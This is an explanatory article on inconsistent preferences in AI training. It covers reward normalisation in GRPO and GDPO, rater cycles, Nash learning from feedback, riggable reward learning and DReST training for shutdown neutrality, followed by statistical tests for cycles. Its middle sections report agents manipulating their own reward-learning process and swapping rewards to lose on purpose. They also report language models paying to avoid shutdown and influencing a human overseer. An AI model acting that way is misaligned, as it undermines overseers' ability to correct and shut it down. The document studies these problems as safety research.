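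### Reward scaling in language-model training

Language-model training often uses a similar kind of scaling. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response receives a reward. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each response:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If there are several rewards, the simplest approach is to add them up before calculating the advantages. The calculation then shifts and scales all the totals in a group by the same amounts, so their order stays the same.

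But this can discard information. In a group of two responses, if one has a total reward of 0, the other gets the same advantage whether its total is 1 or 2. *GDPO* (2026) addresses this by normalising each reward separately within the group before adding them up. As *Decomposer* (2026) explains, normalising only the total can also let a reward that varies a lot drown out the others. With K rewards and weights w₁ to w_K, GDPO calculates

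advantage = w₁ × (normalised reward 1) + … + w_K × (normalised reward K)

and then normalises the results across the whole training batch, which doesn't change their order within a group.

Suppose the cleaning routines are three kinds of response, the weights are equal, and a group contains only A and B. If a share p of the responses are A, and A and B differ by d on some component, that component's standard deviation is |d| × √(p(1 − p)). Dividing d by this gives the same number for every component, apart from the sign, so the comparison is again a majority vote among the components. The same holds for the other pairs, so GDPO favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. Adding up the rewards before normalising would favour C over either of the others and treat A and B as equal.

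*BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, proves the general point that responses with equal total rewards can get different advantages when each reward is normalised separately. It presents this as a benefit because the training signal retains more information about each reward. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) says that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly. In groups with only two kinds of response, these implicit weights change from pair to pair, which makes the cycle possible.

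Such a cycle could also affect training on a single prompt. A model that mostly writes A and occasionally C would move towards C. If it then mostly wrote C and occasionally B, it would move towards B, and from there it could move back to A. But groups usually contain more than two kinds of response, and in a group with equal numbers of A, B and C, GDPO gives C the highest advantage. If the spread of each reward is similar across groups, the implicit weights are nearly fixed and a cycle is unlikely.

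None of these papers tests whether separate normalisation makes a trained model choose in cycles. An experimenter could test this by training one model with GDPO and another with GRPO on prompts that each allow only two of the three kinds of response. If both learned their training signals perfectly, the GDPO model would choose in a cycle, while the GRPO model would choose C whenever it was available.

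## What if the training signal has no single ranking behind it?

In the cleaning robot example, every routine had a fixed total reward, and the cycle arose only because the designer rescaled the components for each menu. Some training signals have no fixed total. The designer may have only people's comparisons between pairs of outcomes, the agent may still be learning its reward function while it acts, or the reward for an outcome may depend on the agent's earlier choices.

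### Three consistent raters and a cycle

Developers of language models often show people two responses to a prompt and ask which is better. Suppose three raters compare responses A, B and C, and each rater has a consistent ranking:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | A | B | C |
| Lee | B | C | A |
| Max | C | A | B |

Kim and Max prefer A to B, Kim and Lee prefer B to C, and Lee and Max prefer C to A. Each pair is a majority of the three raters, so the majority preference is cyclic even though no individual rater's preferences are. The cleaning robot's cycle had the same structure, with speed, thoroughness and quietness in place of the raters.

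The cycle disappears if the outcome description includes the person whose judgment counts. If the model's input specifies that the response is for Lee, the model can learn Lee's ranking. But a model that must give everyone the same answer needs a way to combine the three rankings. If the raters gave scores, the designer could add them up and rank the responses by their totals, but a comparison doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one response to another.

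### Fitting one number to each response

The usual method is to fit a reward model, which assigns a number r to each response. It typically assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

so a larger difference in reward means a more lopsided vote. This formula can't represent the cycle, because it gives each response a single number.

If the raters compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. If they instead compare A with B four times as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit is about 0.23 for A, 0 for C and −0.23 for B.

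| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Prediction from equal data | Prediction with extra A–B data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 67% | 50% | 61% |
| B or C | 67% | 50% | 44% |
| C or A | 67% | 50% | 44% |

With the extra data, the reward model ranks two of the three pairs in the opposite order to the majority. A language model that maximises this reward always writes A, although two of the three raters prefer C to A. If the raters had compared B with C most often instead, the language model would always write B. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help, because the error comes from the formula.

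The language model's choices are consistent in either case. An observer would find that they fit a ranking and might wrongly conclude that the raters as a group share it.

### A game between two copies of the model

Another approach, which Munos and colleagues named Nash learning from human feedback in 2024, treats the comparisons as a game. Two copies of a language model answer the same prompt, and each copy's payoff is the share of raters who prefer its answer. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, which in this game is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

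Always writing A is not an equilibrium, because C beats it two thirds of the time. The same goes for always writing B or always writing C. As in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to write each response a third of the time. Against an opponent who always writes A, this mixture wins half the time when it also writes A (counting a tie as half a win), a third of the time when it writes B, and two thirds of the time when it writes C. The average is

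(1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 1/2

and it is the same against B and C.

The shares are equal only because the three majorities are the same size. In general, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The margins are 60, 20 and 20 points, so the equilibrium is to write C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each. If one response beats every other, the equilibrium is to write that response every time.

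An algorithm can approach the equilibrium by repeatedly making a response more likely if it does well against the current policy. Suppose the model writes A half the time, B 30% and C 20%. Against this mixture, C wins 53% of the time, A 52% and B 45%, so the update increases C's share the most. Once C is common, B does better, and once B is common, A does. The shares keep cycling, but with small enough steps, each response's average share over training comes close to a third.

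Nash training passes the raters' disagreement on to the model, whereas fitting a reward model hides it. If a prompt allowed only two of the responses, the equilibrium would be to always write the one the majority preferred. The model would therefore repeat the raters' cycle, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. It would also show menu dependence, since it would never write B when the only alternative was A, but would write B a third of the time when C was also allowed.

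### How common are these cycles?

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a training algorithm for language models that, according to the paper, can be extended to handle "the intransitive preferences we frequently see in practice". But cycles in preference data can come from random errors as well as disagreement, and the two need different remedies.

Random errors can produce many cycles. Suppose one rater has a consistent ranking of three responses but gives the wrong answer to each comparison with probability e. The three answers then form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is 16% when the error rate is 20%. Asking the same questions again would remove most of these cycles, but not a majority cycle like the one among Kim, Lee and Max.

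Majority cycles would be fairly rare if the rankings were random. Three raters can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these (about 6%) produce a cycle. For a very large group of raters, the figure is about 9%. The rate rises with the number of responses and falls if raters tend to agree, so these figures are only a rough guide to real data. Counting cycles directly requires enough raters to compare all three pairs in a set of three responses, but many datasets contain only one pair per prompt.

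### Learning what to value while acting

In the examples so far, the raters' preferences didn't depend on what the agent did. An agent that learns its reward function while acting may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that such an agent may choose a policy that is certain to be worse than an alternative according to every reward function it might learn.

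In one example, a child asks a parent which career to value. If the parent says "banker", the child adopts a reward function that gives a reward of 10, but if the parent says "doctor", the child adopts one that gives only 1, because success as a doctor is harder to achieve. The child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions.

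| Choice | Score by the banker reward | Score by the doctor reward | Reward function the child adopts | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by either reward function. But the child asks the mother, because each choice is scored by the reward function that results from it. In general, the agent maximises the expected value of

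P(R₁ | h) × R₁(h) + P(R₂ | h) × R₂(h) + …

where h is the full history of actions and observations, and P(R | h) is the probability that the learning process assigns to reward function R after that history. The agent can increase this sum by doing well according to the likely reward functions, or by making the generous ones more likely.

An observer who records only careers might see the agent reverse its choice, pursuing banking after one conversation and medicine after another. The reversal disappears if the observer counts the conversation as part of the outcome. The sum is a single reward function over full histories, so the agent's choices between histories fit a ranking. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this combined reward function can't be used to tell whether the agent can manipulate the learning process. A test could therefore find the agent's choices perfectly consistent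 and miss that it can manipulate the process.

### Two conditions that limit manipulation

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions for a good learning process. It is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines the correct reward function, or at least its probabilities, so the agent can only learn about it. It is *unriggable* if the expected reward function, averaged over everything the agent might learn, is the same whatever policy the agent follows.

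Whether the child's learning process meets these conditions depends on what the parents might say:

| What the child believes about the parents | Uninfluenceable? | Unriggable? |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | yes | yes |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | no | yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | no | no |

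If the parents agree, asking either one reveals the same fact. If their answers are independent, the child has an even chance of each career whoever it asks, so it can't favour banking. But when the parents happen to disagree, the career still depends on whom the child asks, not on the environment alone.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that can't change the facts can't change the average. An unriggable process may still be influenceable, but if the set of possible environments is large enough, there is always an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour.

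An unriggable process can still give an agent a reason to manipulate its reward. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions. Whether or not it swaps, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because it is then rewarded when it loses, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

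Unriggability rules out the child's mistake. Armstrong and colleagues prove that with an unriggable process, the best policy never accepts a certain loss of reward under every candidate reward function. For any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy does accept such a loss.

### Asking what the answer would have been

Basing any learning process on what would have happened under a fixed policy makes it uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a reward function written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own reward function. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told to maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody turned the agent on.

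One test of this idea used a grid of twelve squares, with money north of the agent's starting point and a stethoscope south of it. The money was worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracted 0.1 from the reward. The father was one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. A standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked, while a counterfactual agent used the answer the mother would have given.

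When both agents started with the information that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the counterfactual agent went straight to the money and earned a reward of 9.9. The standard agent first walked to the mother, whose answer gave it no new information, and earned a reward of 9.5.

When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoided asking them. As long as it didn't ask, it gave each career a probability of one half, so it expected a reward of 5 from the money. It took the money and scored 4.9 by its own estimate, but −0.1 under the doctor reward. The counterfactual agent took the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

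When the parents' answers were independent, the standard agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected to earn 5.2, but its true average was 2.45 if the mother's answer was the correct one. The counterfactual agent walked to the mother and averaged 5.0.

This fix assumes that the designer can say in advance what counts as a correct answer. In the grid, the designer stipulated that the mother was right. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process that lets people change the reward function while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who expects to make mistakes may still want to be able to change the reward function during the run, even though the agent could manipulate those changes.

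### A reward that falls with repetition

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) deliberately design a reward that doesn't give the agent a complete ranking of outcomes, to keep it from resisting shutdown. An agent that prefers longer trajectories has a reason to resist, while one that prefers shorter trajectories has a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by behaving badly. The researchers therefore train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length.

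Their method is called DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent plays the same small game many times, and its reward shrinks when it repeats a trajectory length that it has already chosen often. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin worth c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1,
- N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length,
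- k is the number of available lengths, and
- m is the most that the agent could collect in a trajectory of that length.

Dividing by m gives the best trajectory of each length the same reward before the discount. The term (i − 1)/k is the number of times each length would have been chosen if the agent had chosen them all equally often, so the exponent measures how much the agent has overused the chosen length.

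Suppose λ is 0.9 and trajectories have two possible lengths, long and short. The multiplier in the first round is 1. In the second round it is 0.95 if the agent repeats its first length and 1.05 if it switches. After ten long trajectories in a row, it is 0.59 for another long one and 1.69 for a short one.

An agent that remembered its earlier choices could alternate between the lengths. Thornley and colleagues prevent this by making all the rounds look identical, so the agent has to use the same probabilities every time. They prove that every optimal policy then chooses between the lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible within each length. An ordinary Markov reward can't make an even mixture the only optimal policy, for the same reason that it can't train an agent to play rock-paper-scissors. DReST can do so because its reward depends on earlier choices that the agent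 can't see.

### Coins and a button that delays shutdown

In the main experiment, a run on a small grid lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds four more. The grid has coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The agent does best by collecting the coin worth 2 in a short run and the coin worth 3 in a long run.

Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with a default reward equal to the value of the coin. Each agent played 131,072 rounds. The default agents nearly always pressed the button and took the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 when they pressed it and the coin worth 2 when they didn't.

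Two scores summarise this behaviour. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it ranges from 0, if the agent always chooses the same one, to 1, if it chooses each half the time. *Usefulness* is the average share of the coin value available in a run of the chosen length that the agent collects. The DReST agents scored 0.995 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness, compared with 0.199 and 0.936 for the default agents.

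The designer may not know the right value of m for a more complicated task. Thornley and colleagues therefore ran a version without dividing by m, in which one coin was worth 1 and the value of the other varied from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. A score of 0.5 corresponds to choosing one length about 89% of the time, so with a rough estimate of m the agent still chooses randomly but may favor one length.

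### Why this is a gap and not a cycle

A DReST agent always chooses a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1. But it chooses at random between either of these and a short run with a coin worth 1, so improving the long run doesn't settle the choice, as in the earlier test for incompleteness. If the agent were indifferent between the short run and each long run, it would also have to be indifferent between the two long runs, which it isn't. Thornley and colleagues conclude that the agent's preferences are incomplete.

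These preferences don't form a cycle, because the agent has definite preferences only between runs of the same length, and it ranks those runs by their coins. The agent therefore has two separate rankings, one for short runs and one for long runs.

An observer who sees each choice only once could still mistake the gap for a cycle. The agent reliably chooses the better long run over the worse one. A quarter of the time, it will also choose the short run over the better long run and the worse long run over the short run, which makes the three choices look like a cycle. Repeating the choices shows that the two involving the short run are random.

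The gap also depends on how the observer describes outcomes. A DReST agent maximises expected return over a whole series of rounds, so its policies have a complete ranking, with an even mixture of lengths at the top. Its preferences are incomplete only if each round counts as a separate outcome. That description is the one that matters for shutdown, because shutdown happens within a round.

### How a gap could turn into a cycle

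When outcomes depend on chance, a plausible rule for handling gaps can create a cycle. Thornley and colleagues consider an agent that wants to make money but has no preference between runs of different lengths. Suppose it prefers one gamble to another if the first is better in most cases and worse in none. In this simplified version of their example, a number is the amount of money, and each of three cases is equally likely:

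| Gamble | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

A gives more reward than B in the first two cases, and the agent can't compare them in the third because their lengths differ, so it prefers A to B. In the same way, it prefers B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A. Each case works like a vote between two options, or an abstention when the agent can't compare them.

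Thornley and colleagues argue that a capable agent would avoid this cycle by having no preference between gambles that share only some of their possible lengths. It could still prefer one gamble to another when both have exactly the same possible lengths, even if the probabilities of those lengths differ.

### Would the agent resist shutdown half the time?

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses randomly between short and long runs need not choose randomly between allowing and resisting shutdown, because an agent in the real world can never be certain how long it will run. If it allows shutdown, it might have a 99% chance of stopping now and a 1% chance of stopping later, while if it resists, the chances might be reversed. Both lengths are possible either way, so the agent can prefer one action to the other.

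According to one argument, an agent that doesn't care how long it runs before being shut down will prefer to allow shutdown if resisting means giving anything up. The agent is like a customer in an ice cream shop who likes all the flavours equally and spins a wheel to choose one. It would be strange for this customer to pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. The agent should likewise be unwilling to give anything up to change the probabilities of running for longer or shorter. If it did, its policy would be dominated, because it could have shifted the same probabilities without giving anything up in situations where it was already choosing at random.

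This argument doesn't apply if the agent gives up nothing by resisting. It also assumes that an agent trained on choices with guaranteed outcomes will extend its neutrality to gambles, which experiments can test.

### Larger networks and language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with two common algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on grids not used in training. A later post about this work, with the same title, adds results for two language models, which had to choose between descriptions of short and long options.

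| Agent | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

DReST made the PPO and A2C agents more useful on new grids, although the default agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting randomly kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

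The post also describes a test of whether the language models would give up some of their score to avoid shutdown. In each of 500 prompts, a model could make long runs more likely, but doing so lowered its score at each length. For example, suppose short and long runs are equally likely and score 4 and 20, for an average of 12. If the model interferes in this way, the scores fall to 3 and 19, but the long run becomes 90% likely and the average rises to 17.4. An agent that maximises its expected score interferes, while a neutral agent doesn't.

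DReST reduced the average probability of interfering from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama, whereas the theory predicts zero after training. However, the share of prompts in which interfering was the most likely choice fell from 59% for Qwen and 53% for Llama to less than 1% for both.

Further tests checked whether the models had learned the intended preference or had only learned to avoid interfering. When interfering raised the score at each length, Qwen correctly favoured it. Llama still tended not to interfere, so part of its improvement may come from learning to avoid options that affect shutdown in general. In an earlier test, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer, and DReST reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

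### What does neutrality cost?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them. A neutral agent ignores this benefit. The usefulness score does not measure this loss, because it compares the agent's performance only with the best possible performance in a run of the same length.

Suppose the coin worth 3 in the main experiment were worth 100. An ideal default agent would collect 100 every time. An ideal DReST agent would collect 100 in half its runs and 2 in the other half, for an average of 51. Both would get a usefulness score of 1. In Thorstad's version, the loss has no upper limit, because the coins available in the longer run can be worth any amount.

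Thornley and colleagues chose the score because rewarding the total number of coins would teach the agent to prefer longer runs. Cullen and colleagues also acknowledge that the score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They expect that when outcomes are uncertain, a neutral agent will behave like one that maximises expected utility but is convinced it can't affect how long it runs. Such an agent would still work hard at its task, but it would pass up opportunities to do better by running longer. They plan to measure how much this reduces its performance.

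Thorstad thinks that whether DReST is worth the loss of performance depends on how likely advanced agents are to resist shutdown when continuing to run would be catastrophic. The existing arguments that they are likely to resist are, in Thorstad's view, incomplete. Supporters of DReST see it as a backup in case an agent learns the wrong goals, and on that view some loss of performance may be acceptable.

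Neutrality is a useful backup for good goals only if it is more reliable than they are, and it might be just as hard to instil in an advanced agent. Thornley and colleagues think it will be easier, because the rule is simple and a designer can observe the length of a run directly. Cullen and colleagues intend to test this by comparing how well neutrality and other trained properties carry over to unfamiliar situations.

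A neutral agent could also create agents that aren't neutral. One of the researchers concedes, in a reply to a reader of the post, that neutrality alone doesn't rule this out. But exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and making a capable agent that isn't would probably require a new training process. A neutral agent also wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing in order to avoid being shut down, so people would have a better chance of noticing.

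## How is inconsistency measured?

An observer who sees each choice only once can mistake random choosing for a cycle, as could happen with the DReST agents. Most measures therefore start from how often an agent picks each option when the same choice comes up many times. Suppose an experimenter offers an agent four prizes, two at a time, and runs each of the six choices 90 times:

| Choice | Times the agent picks the first prize | Share | Odds | Log-odds (base 2) |
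|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 80 | 89% | 8 to 1 | 3 |
| B or C | 72 | 80% | 4 to 1 | 2 |
| C or A | 60 | 67% | 2 to 1 | 1 |
| A or D | 80 | 89% | 8 to 1 | 3 |
| B or D | 72 | 80% | 4 to 1 | 2 |
| C or D | 72 | 80% | 4 to 1 | 2 |

The agent usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. It usually chooses each of these three over D. The last column shows how many times even odds must be doubled to reach the odds in the table.

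### Counting cycles

The simplest measure is the share of triples whose majority choices form a cycle. Four prizes can be grouped into four triples, and only one of these, A, B and C, forms a cycle, so the share is 25%.

With many outcomes, it is quicker to count the consistent triples and subtract them from the total to get the number of cycles. In a consistent triple, exactly one outcome beats both of the others, so an outcome that beats w others comes top in w(w − 1)/2 consistent triples. A, B and C each beat two others, so each comes top in one triple. Three of the four triples are therefore consistent, and the fourth is a cycle. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, give an equivalent formula that dates back to Kendall and Smith in 1940.

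An agent choosing at random would also average a share of 25%, because if there are no ties, the three majorities in a triple can fall in eight ways, two of which are cycles. The share also does not reflect how strong each preference is. If the agent had picked C over A 46 times instead of 60, the share would still be 25%.

Counting can also miss cycles. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and planted two overlapping cycles. A test based on counting cyclic triples detected the inconsistency in 8% of simulations. A test that added up how far every pair departed from the best-fitting scores detected it in 82%. Both kinds of test work only if the comparisons form a loop. If the experimenter offers only A or B, B or C, and C or D, some ranking will fit whatever the agent chooses.

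### Could chance have produced the cycle?

An agent's choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity if, whenever it picks X over Y at least half the time and Y over Z at least half the time, it also picks X over Z at least half the time. The condition applies to the agent's true choice rates, which an experimenter can only estimate.

The evidence for a cycle is only as strong as the evidence for its weakest preference. Here that is C over A, where the agent chose C in 60 of 90 runs. An agent with no preference between the two would choose C at least that often in about one experiment in a thousand, so chance is a poor explanation. With only nine runs per pair, the same share would be 6 out of 9, and an agent with no preference would choose C at least that often a quarter of the time.

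An experiment may fail to find a cycle only because it was too small. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) therefore reverses the usual test, making a failure of transitivity the hypothesis that the data must reject. Suppose the experimenter changes something in the environment, and the agent now picks A over C 60 times out of 90 while its other choices stay the same. Toyoda's statistic is then 10.2, well above the 4.23 needed at the 5% level, which is evidence of a ranking. With the same shares but only 30 runs per pair, the statistic would be 3.4, too low to conclude anything.

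Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter test that requires the agent to pick X over Z at least as often as it picks X over Y and at least as often as it picks Y over Z. Moderate transitivity only requires the first rate to be at least as high as the lower of the other two. In the table, the agent picks C over A 67% of the time and A over D 89% of the time, so the strong test requires it to pick C over D at least 89% of the time. It does so only 80% of the time. This triple therefore passes the weak and moderate tests but fails the strong one, even though the agent's majority choices fit the ranking C, A, D.

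A failure of strong transitivity is therefore weak evidence of a cycle. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review that found plenty of evidence that people violate the strong condition but little that they violate the weak one. Sampling error also easily produces violations of the strong condition. The three rates for B, C and D are all 80%, which just satisfies it. If those are the true rates, a repeat of the experiment would fail more than half the time, because the measured rate for B over D must be at least as high as both of the others to pass. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how worms choose between odours, accounts for sampling error by simulating each triple 10,000 times with realistic errors and reporting how often it falls into each class.

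Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, measure the size of the violations. They order the outcomes by average win rate, here A, B, C, D, and calculate how far each triple falls short of strong transitivity. In the triple A, B, C, A should beat C at least 89% of the time but does so only 33%, a shortfall of 56 percentage points. The other three triples have no shortfall, so the average is 14 points. They then simulate choices from a single set of scores with random noise and check whether noise alone often produces an average that large.

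### Could the agent be switching between rankings?

An agent might have several consistent rankings and use a different one from run to run. If it used the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B a third of the time each, it would pick A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each.

No single ranking can put A over B, B over C and C over A, so each run's ranking agrees with at most two of these three preferences. Across runs that each follow a ranking, the rates of the three preferences can add up to at most 2. In the table they add up to 0.89 + 0.80 + 0.67 = 2.36, so no mixture of rankings explains them. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* uses this test on people with brain damage, and notes that with up to five options, choices that pass the test for every triple can always be explained by some mixture of rankings.

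The test assumes that the agent draws its ranking the same way whichever prizes are on offer. If the sum is above 2, that assumption is wrong, and something about the pair itself must be affecting the choice. Rewards scaled to the prizes on offer or a shortcut to one of the prizes would have this effect.

When people make each choice only once, random errors around one ranking can make at most 25% of choice patterns cyclic, and switching between rankings can make at most 8/27 (about 30%) cyclic, according to Butler and Pogrebna (2018) in *Predictably intransitive preferences*. They then designed lotteries to produce cycles more often than either limit allows. In one set, the first lottery paid £15, £15 or £3 with equal probability, the second always paid £10, and the third paid £27, £5 or £5 with equal probability. Each time people faced this set, about 60% chose in a cycle, and 26% repeated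 the same cycle. The most common pattern was to choose the first lottery over the third, the third over the second, and the second over the first.

### Fitting one score to each outcome

If an agent's choices fit a ranking, a single score for each outcome should predict them. In the usual formula, which reward models also use, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and reinforcement learning researchers call an agent that follows it Boltzmann-rational. Elo ratings, used in chess, estimate the same kind of score by adjusting it slightly after each result.

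The best-fitting scores for the table rank the prizes A, B, C, D. They can be tested in two ways. The experimenter can compare the predictions with the data used to fit them, or leave out one pair at a time and predict it from the other five:

| Choice | Actual share for the first prize | Prediction from all six pairs | Prediction with this pair left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 89% | 61% | 26% |
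| B or C | 80% | 51% | 18% |
| C or A | 67% | 37% | 9% |
| A or D | 89% | 87% | 86% |
| B or D | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| C or D | 80% | 80% | 81% |

The scores fitted to all six pairs predict the majority choice in five of them. When each pair is predicted from scores fitted to the other five, only three predictions are right, and all three pairs in the cycle are wrong. For example, A beats B, but the scores fitted without that pair predict that B beats A, because B beats C and C beats A.

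Brown and Young tested how well a ranking predicted their maze agents' choices. They divided the 276 pairs of objects into four groups, fitted Elo scores to three groups at a time, and predicted the fourth. The scores picked the object that the agent reached more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. This is good evidence that the agents' choices came close to fitting a ranking, since nothing in training required it. The remaining tenth could be near-ties or small cycles, which the overall accuracy doesn't distinguish. Checking whether the errors cluster in a few triples would help. dx26 measures the coherence of a whole policy by how likely the policy is to arise from randomly drawn rewards.

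### Splitting the choices into a ranking and a loop

Potential-based shaping adds nothing around a closed loop, because the differences in potential cancel (ignoring discounting). Differences in score cancel in the same way:

(score of A − score of B) + (score of B − score of C) + (score of C − score of A) = 0

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each log-odds is a difference between two scores, so the log-odds around any loop should add up to zero. Around the loop of A, B and C, they add up to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. This sum has a standard error of about 0.7, so it is clearly not zero.

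Jiang and colleagues use this property to split any set of pairwise comparisons into a ranking part, which comes from scores, and a cyclic part, which goes round in loops. This method is called the Hodge decomposition. When every pair has the same number of runs, a prize's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of prizes. A's score is (3 − 1 + 3)/4 = 1.25, B and C both get 0.25, and D gets −1.75. The differences between these scores are the ranking part, and the rest of the log-odds is the cyclic part.

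| Choice | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B or C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C or A | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| A or D | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B or D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C or D | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The agent behaves as if it ranked A first, B and C equal second and D last, plus a loop of strength 2. Without the loop, it would choose A over B by 2 to 1, and the loop raises this to 8 to 1. The loop also makes the agent favor C over A, reversing the ranking. The loop doesn't include D, so an observer can still rely on the agent to avoid D.

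The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole, 19 + 12 = 31, so the cyclic part makes up 39% of the total. Pure noise would put half of the total in the cyclic part on average with four outcomes, and 92% with the 24 objects in Brown and Young's mazes. Because the share expected from noise depends on the number of outcomes, it is safer to compare the cyclic part with its own sampling error, as with the loop sum of 6, than to rely on its percentage.

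The loop sum can also be above zero when the majority choices fit a ranking. For A, B and D, which fit a ranking, the log-odds for A over B and B over D add up to 5, but the log-odds for A over D are only 3. Random slips can cause this mismatch even in an agent with perfectly consistent preferences. An agent that acts at random in a fifth of its runs can't pick one prize over another more than 90% of the time, however strongly it prefers it.

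If a deterministic agent always picks A over B, the odds of it picking A are infinite. The experimenter can instead subtract B's share of the choices from A's, which gives 1 when the agent always picks A. Jiang and colleagues list this difference among several ways to score a comparison.

If the experimenter didn't test every pair of options, an agent can be consistent on every triple tested and still have a longer loop in its choices. The decomposition then separates the cyclic part into loops of three options and longer loops. If most of the inconsistency is in the short loops, the broad ranking may be sound, with only close neighbours out of order. Jiang and colleagues give the example of diners who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

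They also point out that currency markets have the same structure. If exchange rates are consistent, every currency has a single price, and converting money from one currency to a second, then to a third, and back to the first yields no profit. Taking logarithms turns the product of the three exchange rates into a sum, which must be zero.

### Choices from a budget

An agent often has to decide how much of each thing to collect, and economists have a separate set of tests for whether such decisions are consistent. Suppose a robot has 12 units of battery charge each day to use on collecting gold and silver coins, and the charge needed to collect each kind of coin changes from day to day.

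| Day | Charge per gold coin | Charge per silver coin | What the robot collects | Charge used | Charge needed for the other day's coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 gold, 5 silver | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 gold, 2 silver | 12 | 9 |

On day 1 the robot had more than enough charge to collect the coins it chose on day 2, so it reveals a preference for its day 1 choice over its day 2 choice. On day 2 it reveals the opposite preference.

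Choices are inconsistent if they violate the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). A bundle X is revealed preferred to a bundle Y if the agent chose X when it could have afforded Y, or if a chain of such choices connects X to Y. The agent violates GARP if X is revealed preferred to Y but it chooses Y when X costs strictly less than Y.

Afriat's theorem, from 1967, says that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them. The function can always be one that rises with every good and never gives increasing returns. The theorem also provides a way to check. The observer looks for a utility u for each chosen bundle and a positive number λ for each day, which stands for the value of a unit of charge. For the robot, these numbers would have to satisfy

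u₂ − u₁ ≤ λ₁ × (9 − 12) and u₁ − u₂ ≤ λ₂ × (9 − 12)

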